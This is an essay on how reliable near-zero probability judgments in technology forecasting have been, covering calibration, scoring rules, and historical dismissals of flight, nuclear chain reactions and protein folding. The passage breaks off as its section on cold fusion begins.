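# The track record of near-zero probability judgments in technology forecasting

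## What a near-zero forecast claims and how it can be checked

A near-zero judgment about whether a technology will arrive is either a stated probability of a few percent or less, or a word such as "impossible" or "never" that implies one. Some of these judgments proved wrong within years. Powered flight and the nuclear chain reaction were both achieved soon after eminent people had dismissed them, including Ernest Rutherford, who called talk of atomic power "moonshine". Other judgments, such as the one that perpetual motion is impossible, have held. Examples of both kinds are easy to find, so they are weak evidence of how reliable such judgments are. A more useful measure is the share of all developments given almost no chance that happened anyway. That share matters for any decision that rests on a very small probability, including decisions about the chance of a catastrophe from artificial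 intelligence.

Forecasts stated in words have to be converted to numbers before anyone can tally them. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), sets the official conversion for American intelligence agencies and equates "almost no chance" and "remote" with 1–5%. Its scale runs from 1% to 99%, so it has no phrase for one in a thousand or for zero. Most people who make predictions about technology follow no scale, and when they say "impossible" they may be making any of four different claims.

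### Four claims that "impossible" can make

Suppose an inventor in 1960 shows an engineer a sketch of a backpack that collects two litres of drinking water a day from desert air, and the engineer calls it impossible.

The engineer may mean that a law of physics forbids the machine. That is false, because desert air contains water vapour and a machine with a source of energy can condense it. The engineer would have been right if the inventor had promised water with no energy from any source, including sunlight. Or the engineer may mean that nobody can build the machine by known means, because the compressors of 1960 are too heavy to carry. This is a conditional dismissal, which rules out building the machine by a named method or with present knowledge but leaves other routes open. The engineer may also mean that nobody will build it before a certain date, such as 1980. Finally, the engineer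 may accept that somebody will build it one day but expect it to remain a curiosity that nobody uses.

Suppose that in 1990 a chemist discovers a material that absorbs vapour at night and releases it when warmed. Someone then builds a working backpack, but its water costs forty times as much as water from a lorry. The engineer was wrong about physics but right about compressors, about 1980 and, so far, about practical use. One historian could therefore list the remark as a failed prediction and another as a sound one, with both quoting it accurately.

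The four claims also need different support. Constructor theory, an attempt to restate physics in terms of which tasks can and cannot be done, has a strict test for the strongest claim. *Constructor Theory of Probability* (2015) counts a task as impossible only if a law of physics forbids anyone from carrying it out with arbitrary accuracy and reliability. *Constructor Theory* (2012) applies the same standard to actual disputes and finds that arguments over controlled fusion, and once over aeroplanes and nuclear power, were "more about the participants' intuitions than science". That seems fair, but someone who cannot cite such a law may still have decent grounds for saying 1%, and the test does not help judge those grounds.

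Historical dismissals are often ambiguous in the same way as the engineer's. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke collected several in a 1962 essay, which Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017) reprints. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that astronomers could never know the chemical make-up of the heavenly bodies. He was right about every instrument of his time, but within half a century of his death astronomers proved the "never" wrong by using the spectroscope to determine composition from starlight. Charles Babbage's biographer granted that Babbage's mechanical computer, the Analytical Engine, was possible in principle, but predicted that it would "doubtless" remain possible only in principle forever. Nobody has completed that machine, as the editor of the reprint points out, yet by the 1940s engineers were building electronic computers on its principles. Whether the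 biographer was right depends on whether the prediction concerned only the mechanical device or any machine that used its principles.

### Calibration and the choice of cases

Once the claims are clear, a set of forecasts can be tested for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of the events that forecasters put at 1%, about 1 in 100 should happen. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts by stated probability and averaging the outcomes in each group. MacKay (2025) describes the same procedure with bins in *Who has the best probabilities?* A forecaster who puts some events in a 30% bin checks whether about 30% of them happened.

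A forecaster can set a probability too low or too high. A forecast of 0.1% for events that happen 1% of the time is ten times too low, and people who rely on it go unprepared. A forecast of 5% for events that happen 0.1% of the time is fifty times too high, and people take precautions they did not need. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) calls these results "false reassurance" and "crying wolf". Collections of famous blunders in technology forecasting contain only forecasts that were too low, and nobody collects the inventions that were given a 5% chance and deserved far less.

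To set a small probability, forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. But they can disagree about which events count as similar. If inventors proposed 200 portable appliances in the 1950s and 4 reached the market within thirty years, the base rate would be 2%. If 20 of those proposals already had a working laboratory model and 3 of the 20 succeeded, the base rate for that group would be 15%. Each of these sets of past cases is a reference class, and the backpack's chances look more than seven times as high in the narrower one.

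A worse problem is the selection effect that arises when somebody collects cases because of how they turned out. Clarke's essay is a good example. From its examples Clarke drew a "law" that when a distinguished but elderly scientist calls something impossible, the scientist "is very probably wrong". This is a claim about how often such dismissals are wrong, and a handful of remembered failures cannot support it. If forecasters give each of 1,000 developments a well-judged 1% chance, about ten will happen. An author who writes up only those ten shows the reader ten failures out of ten, even though the forecasts were well calibrated. The bias can also run the other way. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Clarke's Laws* records Isaac Asimov's corollary that when the public rallies with great fervour to an idea that such scientists denounce, the scientists are probably right. Asimov was writing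 about pseudoscience, where a collector will mostly find dismissals that proved correct.

Statisticians call the general problem the forecaster's dilemma. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that if reviewers look only at cases where something extreme occurred, even the most skilful forecasts will look bad whenever the events are hard to predict. Sorting cases by forecast instead of by outcome avoids this problem. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* explains that selecting by outcome also gives forecasters who expect scrutiny only after a disaster an incentive to exaggerate the chance of one.

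Open-ended dismissals introduce another bias, because a claim that something will "never" happen can be proven wrong at any time but can't be proven right. The number of failures in a fixed list of such claims can therefore rise over time but not fall. Anyone counting them has to pick a cut-off date and decide whether to treat the claims not yet proven wrong as correct or undecided, and the share counted as correct depends on that decision.

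### How many cases a small probability needs

Checking small probabilities takes many cases, even with a complete and fairly chosen list. Suppose an event has chance *p* in each of *n* independent trials. The chance that it never occurs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if the event has not occurred in *n* trials, the 95% upper bound on its chance per trial is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. If the chance were higher, the event would probably have occurred at least once. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule, for samples above 30, to surgeons who read of operations with a complication rate of zero.

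The rule makes near-zero technology forecasts hard to support. Even if 100 dismissals all prove correct, the true failure rate could still be 3%. Supporting a rate of 1% takes about 300 cases without a failure, 0.1% takes about 3,000, and one in a million takes three million. One failure in 3,000 cases raises the upper bound to roughly 0.16%, and lowering it to 0.1% again takes about 4,700 cases in total.

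Refuting a small probability takes far fewer cases than confirming one. If forecasters give 100 developments a 0.1% chance each and one of them happens, bad luck is a fair explanation, since that would occur about one time in eleven. Two or more would happen by luck in only about one in 200 such sets. A modest list can therefore discredit a claim of one in a thousand if nobody chose its entries for their outcomes, but it can't confirm one. Overcautious forecasts are also easy to detect, since 60 cases without an event are enough to cast doubt on a 5% forecast.

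The arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent, but dismissals of technology often are not. If fifty experts reject fifty different projects for the same reason, one discovery can overturn all fifty rejections, so together they provide little more evidence than a single case would.

A forecaster may also use evidence other than a count. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) argues that analysts should combine the count with whatever else they know, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative" because a bound set high out of caution can backfire when someone uses it in a later decision. A forecaster can put the chance of a working perpetual-motion machine below 0.1% without watching 3,000 of them fail, because the conservation of energy supplies far stronger grounds. The engineer with the backpack has no such law and can offer a theory of what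 is hard, but the record of similar theories is what is in question.

### Brier and log scores

Forecasting tournaments may help with this problem because they produce thousands of scored predictions, but how much we can learn from them about near-zero judgments depends on the scoring rule. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Lower is better for both. Some authors flip the sign or double the Brier score, which doesn't change how forecasters rank. Both are proper scores, which means, as MacKay explains, that forecasters get the best expected result by stating the probability they really believe.

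The Brier and log scores differ sharply for forecasts near zero. Suppose the true rate is 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%. In 99 cases out of 100 the event does not occur, and the forecaster does slightly better than a rival who says 1%, by 0.0001 in Brier score and 0.009 in log score. In the remaining case the forecaster does worse, by 0.018 in Brier score and 2.3 in log score. On average, the 0.1% forecast scores worse by 0.000081 in Brier score and about 0.014 in log score. The same calculation for other forecasts gives the following results.

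| Stated probability (true rate 1%) | Expected extra Brier score | Expected extra log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | infinite |
| 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.014 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 1.9% | 0.000081 | 0.0026 |
| 10% | 0.0081 | 0.071 |

If the true probability is 1%, forecasts of 0.1% and 1.9% receive the same expected Brier penalty because they are equally far from it. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) derives this symmetry in general. Under the log score, the expected penalty for 0.1% is about five times that for 1.9%. This is because, as MacKay shows, the expected penalty for a small error is half the squared error times a factor that depends on the scoring rule. For the Brier score, the factor is 2 at every probability. For the log score, it is 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 4 at a probability of 50%, about 100 at 1% and about 1,000 at 0.1%. Serafini and colleagues show that when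 the true rate is 0.1%, a forecast of zero has a better expected Brier score than any forecast above 0.2%. Under the log score, that forecast has an infinite expected penalty.

*Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) reported results from ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasting. Superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in earlier tournaments, had a Brier score of 0.086, and the best language models had 0.103. That gap of 0.017 is about 200 times the expected Brier penalty for forecasting 0.1% on events whose true probability is 1%. Luck can also hide the penalty, because there is a 37% chance that none of 100 such events happens, in which case the overconfident forecaster gets the better result on either score.

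The ranking of real forecasters can change with the choice of score. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers compared ten people who had all forecast the same 21 world events. One, who tended to give extreme probabilities, ranked third by Brier score and last by log score. With only 21 questions, the example shows that rankings can change this much, but not how often they do.

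The best-known tournaments also left out most questions about very unlikely events. According to *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022), the American intelligence research programme that produced the superforecasters used questions about events that experts expected to have between a 10% and a 90% chance of happening. It asked a little more than 400 questions over four years. Even if all of them had been about long shots and none had happened, the result would, by the rule of three, have been consistent with a true rate as high as about 0.75%. Tetlock and colleagues defend the programme, but they say that gains from such methods should shrink toward zero as events get rarer, and that nobody had yet tested the methods on extreme risks. A superforecaster's good record is therefore weak evidence that their 0.1% forecasts are accurate.

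Switching to the log score would help somewhat. *The problem with the Brier score* calls for forecasters to replace the Brier score with scores based on likelihood, partly because these handle forecasts of 0 and 1 properly. But as Merkle and Steyvers note, one wrong forecast of zero permanently ruins a forecaster's average log score, and *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) found forecasts of exactly 0 and 1 "not uncommon" in its data. An organiser who wants log scores has to alter those forecasts first, and the values chosen determine how much the most extreme forecasters lose. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* simply warns users of its forecasting site to be careful with extreme probabilities.

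No scoring rule can make up for a lack of cases, though. Serafini and colleagues calculated how often 10,000 yes-or-no outcomes would separate a correct forecast of 0.1%, which implies about ten events, from a rival forecast of 0.033%, which implies about three. An evaluator using confidence intervals around the difference in scores would identify the correct forecast 21% of the time with the Brier score and 30% of the time with the log score. In nearly all the remaining cases, the result would be inconclusive. Technology forecasting has far fewer than 10,000 comparable cases, so *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes a substitute called reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters try to predict one another's judgments. This provides feedback without waiting for a catastrophe, but a group that shares the same mistake would score well.

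## Flight, nuclear chain reactions and protein folding: dismissals that events overtook

Most accounts of how experts dismissed powered flight and the nuclear chain reaction rely on one quoted line from each critic, and several of those lines are inaccurate or omit a condition the speaker attached. The critics' reasons matter more, because they are all anyone can examine before the outcome is known. Protein folding became a third common example after 2020, but it is a weaker one.

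### Flight

Simon Newcomb, an astronomer and one of the best-known American scientists of the time, made the most detailed case against the aeroplane. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (McClure's Magazine, September 1901), he compared two flying machines of the same design, one twice as large as the other in every dimension. The larger machine weighs eight times as much, because weight grows with volume, but it has only four times the wing surface, so each square foot of wing has to carry twice the load. Newcomb concluded that the smallest machine would fly first, and that it would be built by a watchmaker and carry "nothing heavier than an insect". He argued that a machine for even one man would need "some new metal or some new force".

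The geometry is right, but the conclusion ignores speed. In modern notation the lift on a wing is

*L* = ½*ρv*²*SC*

where *ρ* is the density of the air, *v* the speed, *S* the wing area and *C* a number that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the airflow. If each square foot has to carry twice as much, the pilot can fly √2 times as fast, or about 41% faster, and the lift keeps up. This has a cost. Power equals drag times speed, so if the ratio of lift to drag stays the same, the larger machine needs about 41% more power for each pound it weighs. With the heavy steam engines of the 1890s that was a serious handicap, but it doesn't stop flight at the size of an insect. The Wright brothers' machine of 1903 had wings forty feet across and a petrol engine of about twelve horsepower.

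Newcomb's claim about insects was already false when he made it. In May 1896 Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had flown an unmanned steam-powered model more than half a mile over the Potomac. Its wings were about fourteen feet across.

Newcomb also argued from history. Mathematicians had tried for thousands of years to square the circle before proving it impossible. Nobody in 1800 would have thought to ask for the inventions that changed the nineteenth century, such as the telegraph and the telephone. Newcomb inferred that a goal people had long sought without success was unlikely to be reached. This base-rate argument was not foolish, but its reference class left out what had changed. Earlier inventors had neither light petrol engines nor the record of thousands of glides by Otto Lilienthal and others.

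Newcomb returned to the subject in The Independent on 22 October 1903, two weeks after Langley's full-sized machine fell into the river. *The Prospects for Flying*, a newspaper digest of that article, reports that he repeated the law of squares and cubes. According to his preface to *Side-lights on Astronomy* (1906), the book's chapter on flying machines comes mainly from The Independent and partly from McClure's.

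Newcomb's chapter in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* contains two admissions that undo much of its argument. Newcomb accepted that a wing can bear any required weight if it moves fast enough, and estimated that a surface ten feet square would need a speed of no more than a few hundred feet per second to carry a man. He also accepted Alexander Graham Bell's objection that a builder could escape the law by changing the design, in effect joining many small machines together. Newcomb replied that he meant the law to apply only to machines "on the same model throughout". With that limit, the law rules out a man-carrying aeroplane made by enlarging a toy, which hardly anyone was trying to build.

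The rest of Newcomb's argument was mostly about landing. Only speed keeps an aeroplane up, so he asked how the pilot was "ever going to stop" without falling. He added that any failure of the machinery would be fatal. Pilots land by raising the nose as they slow down, so that the steeper wing angle makes up for the lost speed until the aeroplane touches the ground. If the engine stops, the aeroplane can glide. The Wrights had practised both gliding and landing hundreds of times in 1902, before they had an engine.

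Newcomb thought it had been demonstrated, as completely as any physical fact can be, that nobody could combine "known substances, known forms of machinery, and known forms of force" into a practicable machine for flying long distances. Arthur C. Clarke's 1962 version of the quotation changes "practicable" to "practical" but keeps the conditions. Newcomb said that a substance a hundred times as strong as steel, or a way to reverse gravity, would change the answer. His conditional dismissal was still wrong, because the Wrights used wood, cloth, wire and a petrol engine, all of which were known in 1901. Scientific American made the same point in an editorial after Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York in 1911 in a machine that needed no new force or material.

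On 17 December 1903, two years and three months after the McClure's article and 56 days after the one in The Independent, the Wrights made four flights, the longest lasting 59 seconds. Less than a minute in the air is arguably not "long distances", but by October 1905, according to American Heritage, the brothers could bank, circle and stay up for half an hour at a time. The press and public still knew nothing of these flights, which may be why Newcomb reprinted the argument the following year.

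Lord Kelvin, the most famous British physicist of the period, is supposed to have said in 1895 that "heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible". Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* lists the line first but gives no source. In *The Wright Flyer*, a forum discussion, Mr. Miskatonic checked the remarks on flight credited to Kelvin and could find a source for only one. That remark is genuine, and Pritchard's *Major B. F. S. Baden-Powell, Honorary Fellow* prints it with a facsimile of the letter it comes from.

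The army officer Baden Baden-Powell invited leading scientists to join the Aeronautical Society, which he was trying to revive. Kelvin declined on 8 December 1896, writing that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning" and that he expected no good results from any of the trials then under way. The Wrights flew seven years and nine days later. Kelvin's wording implies a probability near zero, but he was turning down an invitation in a private letter, and he gave no reason that anyone could test.

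The New York Times published the most extreme estimate in an editorial on 9 October 1903, two days after Langley's manned machine failed. The editorial suggested that a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years. A full transcription by AernaLingus, a forum user, shows how the writer reached that figure. The writer supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings might need 1,000 years to evolve proper flight, and a bird with no wings 10,000. The writer then multiplied both numbers by a thousand because inventors work with passive matter, which does not strive to fly as the writer believed birds did. The multiplier had no basis, and the comparison with evolution was also wrong, because an engineer can redesign a wing between trials. The editorial was as much mockery as forecast, and the Wright brothers flew a powered aircraft 69 days after it appeared.

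Wilbur Wright's own forecast is the most instructive, because he knew more about the problem than any of these critics. In a November 1908 speech in Paris, excerpted in Great Aviation Quotes, he recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. His pessimism was reasonable, since the brothers' glider that summer had produced far less lift than they had calculated from the standard tables. This was partly because a coefficient for air pressure that engineers had used for more than a century was about 50% too high. That autumn the Wrights built a small wind tunnel, measured lift themselves and redesigned the wings. Wilbur never said flight was "impossible", but his forecast left very little probability of anyone flying within about two years, as the brothers did in 1903.

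### Chain reactions

Physicists knew from 1903 that atoms hold enormous energy, and they argued for decades about whether anyone could release it. Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, doubted early on that anyone could. In *Radio Activity*, an August 1914 interview in the New Zealand Herald, he discussed H. G. Wells's new novel about atomic bombs and called the idea "a dream of the future". He reasoned that no experiment had changed the rate at which radioactive substances decay, which was true, but the eventual solution did not depend on changing that rate.

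Rutherford made his famous "moonshine" remark on 11 September 1933, at a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Its wording varies by source, and the claim became more absolute as it was retold. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, quote Rutherford as calling it "moonshine" to say that people could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". In the Times report, as reproduced in *Advent calendar #23* (2011), he said that anyone looking for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine, but the preceding lines are limited to "these processes" and obtaining energy "in this way". A short cable in the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) omits any such limits and reports that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine. Decades later, the physicist Edward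 Teller recalled the talk for Web of Stories and had Rutherford saying that "this will never happen".

"These processes" meant firing protons at atoms. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had used an accelerator in Rutherford's laboratory to split lithium nuclei with protons, and newspapers had predicted boundless energy. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts (an electronvolt is the energy a proton gains from one volt). But protons and nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other, and most of the protons hit nothing. Badash and colleagues give a success rate of one in 100 million. If each proton carried a million electronvolts, an experimenter would use 100 trillion electronvolts to get 17 million back, about six million times as much energy as the split released. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* gives a higher rate of one in a million, but the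 experimenter would still use about 60,000 times as much energy as the split released. No plausible improvement in accelerators would have closed that gap, and nobody has since built a power station that fires protons at lithium.

Rutherford's remark was therefore correct about the methods known at the time. Several American scientists, including the physicist I. I. Rabi, told the Associated Press that they agreed with it. Ernest Lawrence, who had invented another kind of accelerator, disagreed. He thought it was "purely a matter of marksmanship" and that better aim might solve the problem. Atomic energy did prove obtainable, as Lawrence believed, but by a different method.

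According to the summary in *Advent calendar #23*, the historian of science John Jenkin argues that Rutherford privately thought otherwise, knew neutrons might release nuclear energy, and followed "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" a terrible weapon. Some evidence is consistent with this. In 1916 Rutherford publicly hoped that nobody would succeed in releasing nuclear energy until people had learned to live in peace. Around 1930 he took aside Maurice Hankey, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, and suggested that work on nuclear transformations might one day matter to the country's defence. Badash and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether this was foresight or idle talk.

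Other evidence suggests that Rutherford was not hiding the danger. In an earlier private letter he told a friend not to worry about atomic disintegration, because if it were feasible it would have happened long ago "on this ancient planet". (In 1972 French scientists found that it had happened, when uranium deposits at Oklo in Gabon sustained a natural chain reaction about two billion years earlier.) And in a public lecture in January 1936 Rutherford said that slow neutrons opened up "new possibilities", if someone could produce them in quantity with little energy. He would hardly have pointed to the most promising route if he had wanted to hide the danger. It seems more likely that he disliked newspaper speculation, doubted that known methods would work and kept an open mind about neutrons.

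Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany that year, took the 1933 remark as a challenge. His first idea, which he proposed to Rutherford, was a chain in which alpha particles would knock protons out of light elements and the protons would split lithium, producing more alpha particles. It could not work at the hit rates of the time, and Szilard told Teller that he had been "thrown out of Rutherford's office". On a walk in London he had a better idea, which was to use neutrons, because they have no charge and nuclei don't repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, each reaction could set off two more, and ten rounds of doubling would turn one reaction into about a thousand.

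Szilard, the leading believer in nuclear chain reactions, came close to dropping the idea just as it became practical. He applied for a patent on the neutron chain reaction in the spring of 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He did not know which element would work, and he put his hopes in beryllium and then indium, but both failed. In the last days of 1938 he asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. A month later, after reading about the splitting of uranium, he cabled London to disregard the request.

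Other eminent physicists also voiced doubts. After Albert Einstein spoke to reporters in Pittsburgh in December 1934, a newspaper reported in a headline that he had "spiked" the hope of atomic energy. The milder remark usually linked to this doubt compares bombarding atoms to shooting birds in the dark in a country with few birds, which was also Rutherford's point about hit rates. Niels Bohr went further in January 1936, telling the Royal Danish Academy that the more knowledge of nuclear reactions advanced, "the remoter this goal seems to become". He based this on a trend in the study of reactions that turned out not to matter.

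The Soviet theorist Lev Landau handled the uncertainty better. Asked in 1934 whether nuclear energy was a fantasy, he replied that it looked like one with charged particles, but that a reaction started by neutrons would be enough if it released more neutrons. This was a very good conditional forecast because Landau identified both the obstacle and the discovery that would remove it. Vladimir Vernadsky, a Russian mineralogist, had written in 1922 that atomic energy would inevitably come, perhaps soon and perhaps in a century. The biochemist J. B. S. Haldane also expected it, but only after people had travelled to the moon, which actually happened 27 years after atomic energy arrived.

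The reaction that Landau had described was already occurring in laboratories, but nobody had recognised it. From 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and thought they were making new, heavier elements, when some of the uranium was splitting in two. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested this possibility in 1934, but few physicists took notice. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium, an element about half as heavy as uranium, among the products. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus had divided and that each division, or fission, released about 200 million electronvolts.

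Some physicists dismissed fission even after it had happened. When Luis Alvarez told Robert Oppenheimer the news in Berkeley, Oppenheimer offered a proof, based on energy barriers, that it was impossible. A few hours later Alvarez showed him the fission pulses on an oscilloscope, and within minutes Oppenheimer was suggesting that fission should also release neutrons.

In early 1939 it was still unknown whether fission released those extra neutrons. Around 1 February Szilard urged Fermi, by then at Columbia University, to keep results secret from Germany. Fermi answered "Nuts!" In Szilard's later recollection, Rabi went to ask Fermi what he meant, and Fermi explained that a chain reaction was only a "remote possibility". When Rabi asked what "remote" meant, Fermi said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent was not remote if they might die of it.

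Fermi's estimate of 10% was not a near-zero judgment, though people often tell this story as one of a great physicist failing to see what was coming. Ten percent is twice the upper limit that American intelligence agencies now set for "remote". A single success is also almost no evidence about whether Fermi was miscalibrated. But the story does show that the word "remote" hid a disagreement. Szilard and Fermi could both have accepted 10% and still differed over secrecy, since Szilard was thinking about the consequences if the reaction worked.

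Experiments in Paris and New York that spring settled the question by showing that each fission released between two and four neutrons. Later work put the average at about 2.5, so a chain reaction keeps going if at least 40% of the neutrons cause another fission, even if the rest escape or are absorbed by other material. Fermi changed his mind about secrecy in March and spent the next three and a half years reducing these losses, with his team using very pure graphite to slow the neutrons. On 2 December 1942 in Chicago, they started, controlled and shut down the first reactor.

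That was just under nine years and three months after the moonshine speech, eight years after Einstein's remark, and less than seven years after Bohr's. Fission supplied what Rutherford had asked for in 1936, a source of neutrons that required almost no energy.

In April 1939 Bohr argued that nobody could separate enough uranium-235, the rare form that fissions most easily, to make a bomb, because it would "take the entire efforts of a country". In 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb needed only a few kilograms of it, where earlier estimates had run to tons. The United States then built huge plants to separate it. Bohr had been roughly right about the scale of the work but had wrongly assumed that no country would take it on.

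### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. Biologists wanted to predict the shape from the sequence because measuring it in the laboratory could take months or years. The argument most often cited against this goal comes from the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal's 1969 talk *How to Fold Graciously*. Levinthal calculated that a protein of 150 amino acids has some 10³⁰⁰ possible configurations, even if the angles along the chain are distinguished only to about a tenth of a radian. A protein folds within seconds, which leaves time to try perhaps 10⁸ of them.

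Levinthal concluded that proteins do not find their shape by random search. He suggested that neighbouring parts of the chain quickly form stable pieces that guide the rest of the folding. He drew no conclusion about what scientists could predict, and had himself been modelling proteins on a computer in the 1960s. In 1992, Robert Zwanzig, Attila Szabo and Biman Bagchi calculated that an energy penalty for each locally wrong configuration, only a few times the energy of ordinary thermal motion, is enough to cut the search to a realistic time.

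A more formal obstacle appeared in 1993, when Ron Unger and John Moult proved that finding a protein's lowest-energy shape is NP-hard in a simplified model that places the amino acids on a grid. Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved a similar result in 1998 for a model with only two types of amino acid. A fast method that solved every case of an NP-hard problem would also yield fast methods for a large family of other problems, and nobody has found such a method. But the proofs cover all possible sequences, including ones that would never fold properly in a cell. Evolution has mostly kept sequences that fold reliably, and these may be much easier to solve. The proofs also concern exact solutions, and a biologist can use a very good approximation.

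Moult evidently did not think the proof settled the matter, because a year later he helped found CASP, a contest in protein structure prediction. Every two years, teams predict protein shapes that experimenters have measured but not yet published. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how many amino acids lie close to their true positions. The organisers consider a score of about 90 comparable to an experiment. On the hardest targets, the best team in 2016 had a median score of around 40. AlphaFold, a system from the Google company DeepMind, came close to 60 in 2018. In 2020 its successor, AlphaFold 2, had a median of 87 on the hardest targets and 92.4 overall.

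DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on roughly 170,000 known protein structures. For each new protein, the model also uses the sequences of related proteins in other species, because two positions that tend to change together over evolution often touch in the folded shape. It predicts the structure without simulating the folding or searching through Levinthal's configurations, the search whose size had worried critics.

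It is hard to find a specialist who called predicting protein structures impossible. Christian Anfinsen had shown by the early 1960s that some proteins refold by themselves in a test tube, and he shared a Nobel Prize in 1972 for work on the link between sequence and shape. Most biologists accepted that the sequence contains the necessary information, but the date of the advance surprised them. Venki Ramakrishnan, who shared a Nobel Prize for the structure of the ribosome, said in 2020 that it came "decades before many people in the field would have predicted". He was commenting on the day of the announcement, and dated forecasts from, say, 2015 would be better evidence. On this evidence, experts expected the advance much later than it came, but protein folding should not count as a near-zero judgment about whether it would come at all.

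### Why the judgments failed

The table shows the time between each statement and the event that overtook it, and what seems to be the statement's main fault. Some of these classifications are debatable.

| Statement | Overtaken by | Interval | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelvin, 1896: no faith in flight except by balloon | Wright flight, 1903 | 7 years | No reason given |
| Newcomb, 1901: carrying a man needs a new metal or force | Wright flight, 1903 | 2 years 3 months | Wrong premise |
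| Wilbur Wright, 1901: no flight for 50 years | Wright flight, 1903 | About 2 years | Wrong premise |
| New York Times, 1903: one to ten million years | Wright flight, 1903 | 69 days | Wrong premise |
| Rutherford, 1933: "moonshine" by present means | Reactor, 1942 | 9 years | Conditional dismissal read as absolute |
| Einstein, 1934: like shooting scarce birds in the dark | Reactor, 1942 | 8 years | Missed alternative route |
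| Bohr, 1936: the goal is getting remoter | Reactor, 1942 | Nearly 7 years | Missed alternative route |
| Fermi, 1939: ten percent | Reactor, 1942 | Nearly 4 years | None, since 10% is not near zero |
| Levinthal, 1969: random search would take too long | AlphaFold 2, 2020 | 51 years | Conditional claim read as absolute |

The claims Rutherford and Levinthal actually made should not count as failures, because proton bombardment still yields no useful power and proteins still don't fold by random search. A tally of expert errors drawn from popular collections will include both men and make experts look worse than they were.

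Failures caused by wrong premises are the most encouraging, because people could have caught the errors at the time. Newcomb's readers could have compared his insect-sized limit with Langley's fourteen-foot model, and Bell found the gap in the scaling argument before the Wrights flew. Wilbur Wright caught his own mistake within months by measuring lift himself. A near-zero estimate deserves more trust if its author has tested its premises like this, and very little if nobody can say what the premises were, as with Kelvin's.

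Missed routes are harder to guard against. A reviewer in 1936 could have checked every number in the case against proton bombardment and found nothing wrong. The mistake was to infer "this will probably not happen" from "none of the methods we know will work", and checking the calculation would not have revealed it. Physicists could have asked, as Landau did, what kind of discovery would make the calculation irrelevant. They could tell from his answer which experiments to watch, though not how likely such a discovery was.

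## Perpetual motion, cold fusion and other dismissals that held

On 3 May 1775 the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris voted to stop examining attempts to square the circle, which means using a ruler and compass to construct a square with exactly the same area as a given circle. It also refused to examine perpetual motion machines. Nobody has since achieved either, but the Academy's argument was incomplete when it voted, much as Newcomb's and Rutherford's were.

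*Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie* (Jacob, 2005) traces the vote to a paper by a Monsieur de la Frainaye, a valet of the duke of Orléans. He had calculated π as 256/81, using his own rule that the square root of a quantity is one eighth of it. The Academy had received more than 300 papers on squaring the circle since 1686, but it had no proof that this was impossible. It had written in its memoirs for 1701 that geometers would long since have declared the task impossible if they were willing to go by strong likelihood alone. Johann Lambert took a first step towards a proof in 1768, which few people noticed, and Ferdinand Lindemann completed the proof in 1882.

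Most of the Academy's published reasons were practical. Its members had learned over seventy years that pointing out the errors persuaded nobody. Many people wrongly believed that governments had promised a large reward. The Academy also said that the obsession had ruined families, although Jacob finds that only about ten of some 150 known authors behaved unreasonably.

The Academy argued against perpetual motion on the physical ground that a force can produce only an effect equal to its cause. Physicists did not establish the conservation of energy as a general law until the 1840s, but by then the assumption that perpetual motion is impossible had already led to correct results. Simon Stevin used it in 1586 to work out how weights balance on a slope, and Sadi Carnot used it in 1824 to find the maximum efficiency of a heat engine. Experiments agreed with both results, so the assumption gained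 support from people who were not trying to build a perpetual motion machine.

### Cold fusion

In March 1989 the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar. They had passed a current through heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen called deuterium. One electrode was palladium, a metal that absorbs deuterium. The cell seemed to give off more heat than chemistry could explain. Other scientists began trying to repeat the experiment within hours, and American laboratories spent tens of millions of dollars investigating the claim that year.

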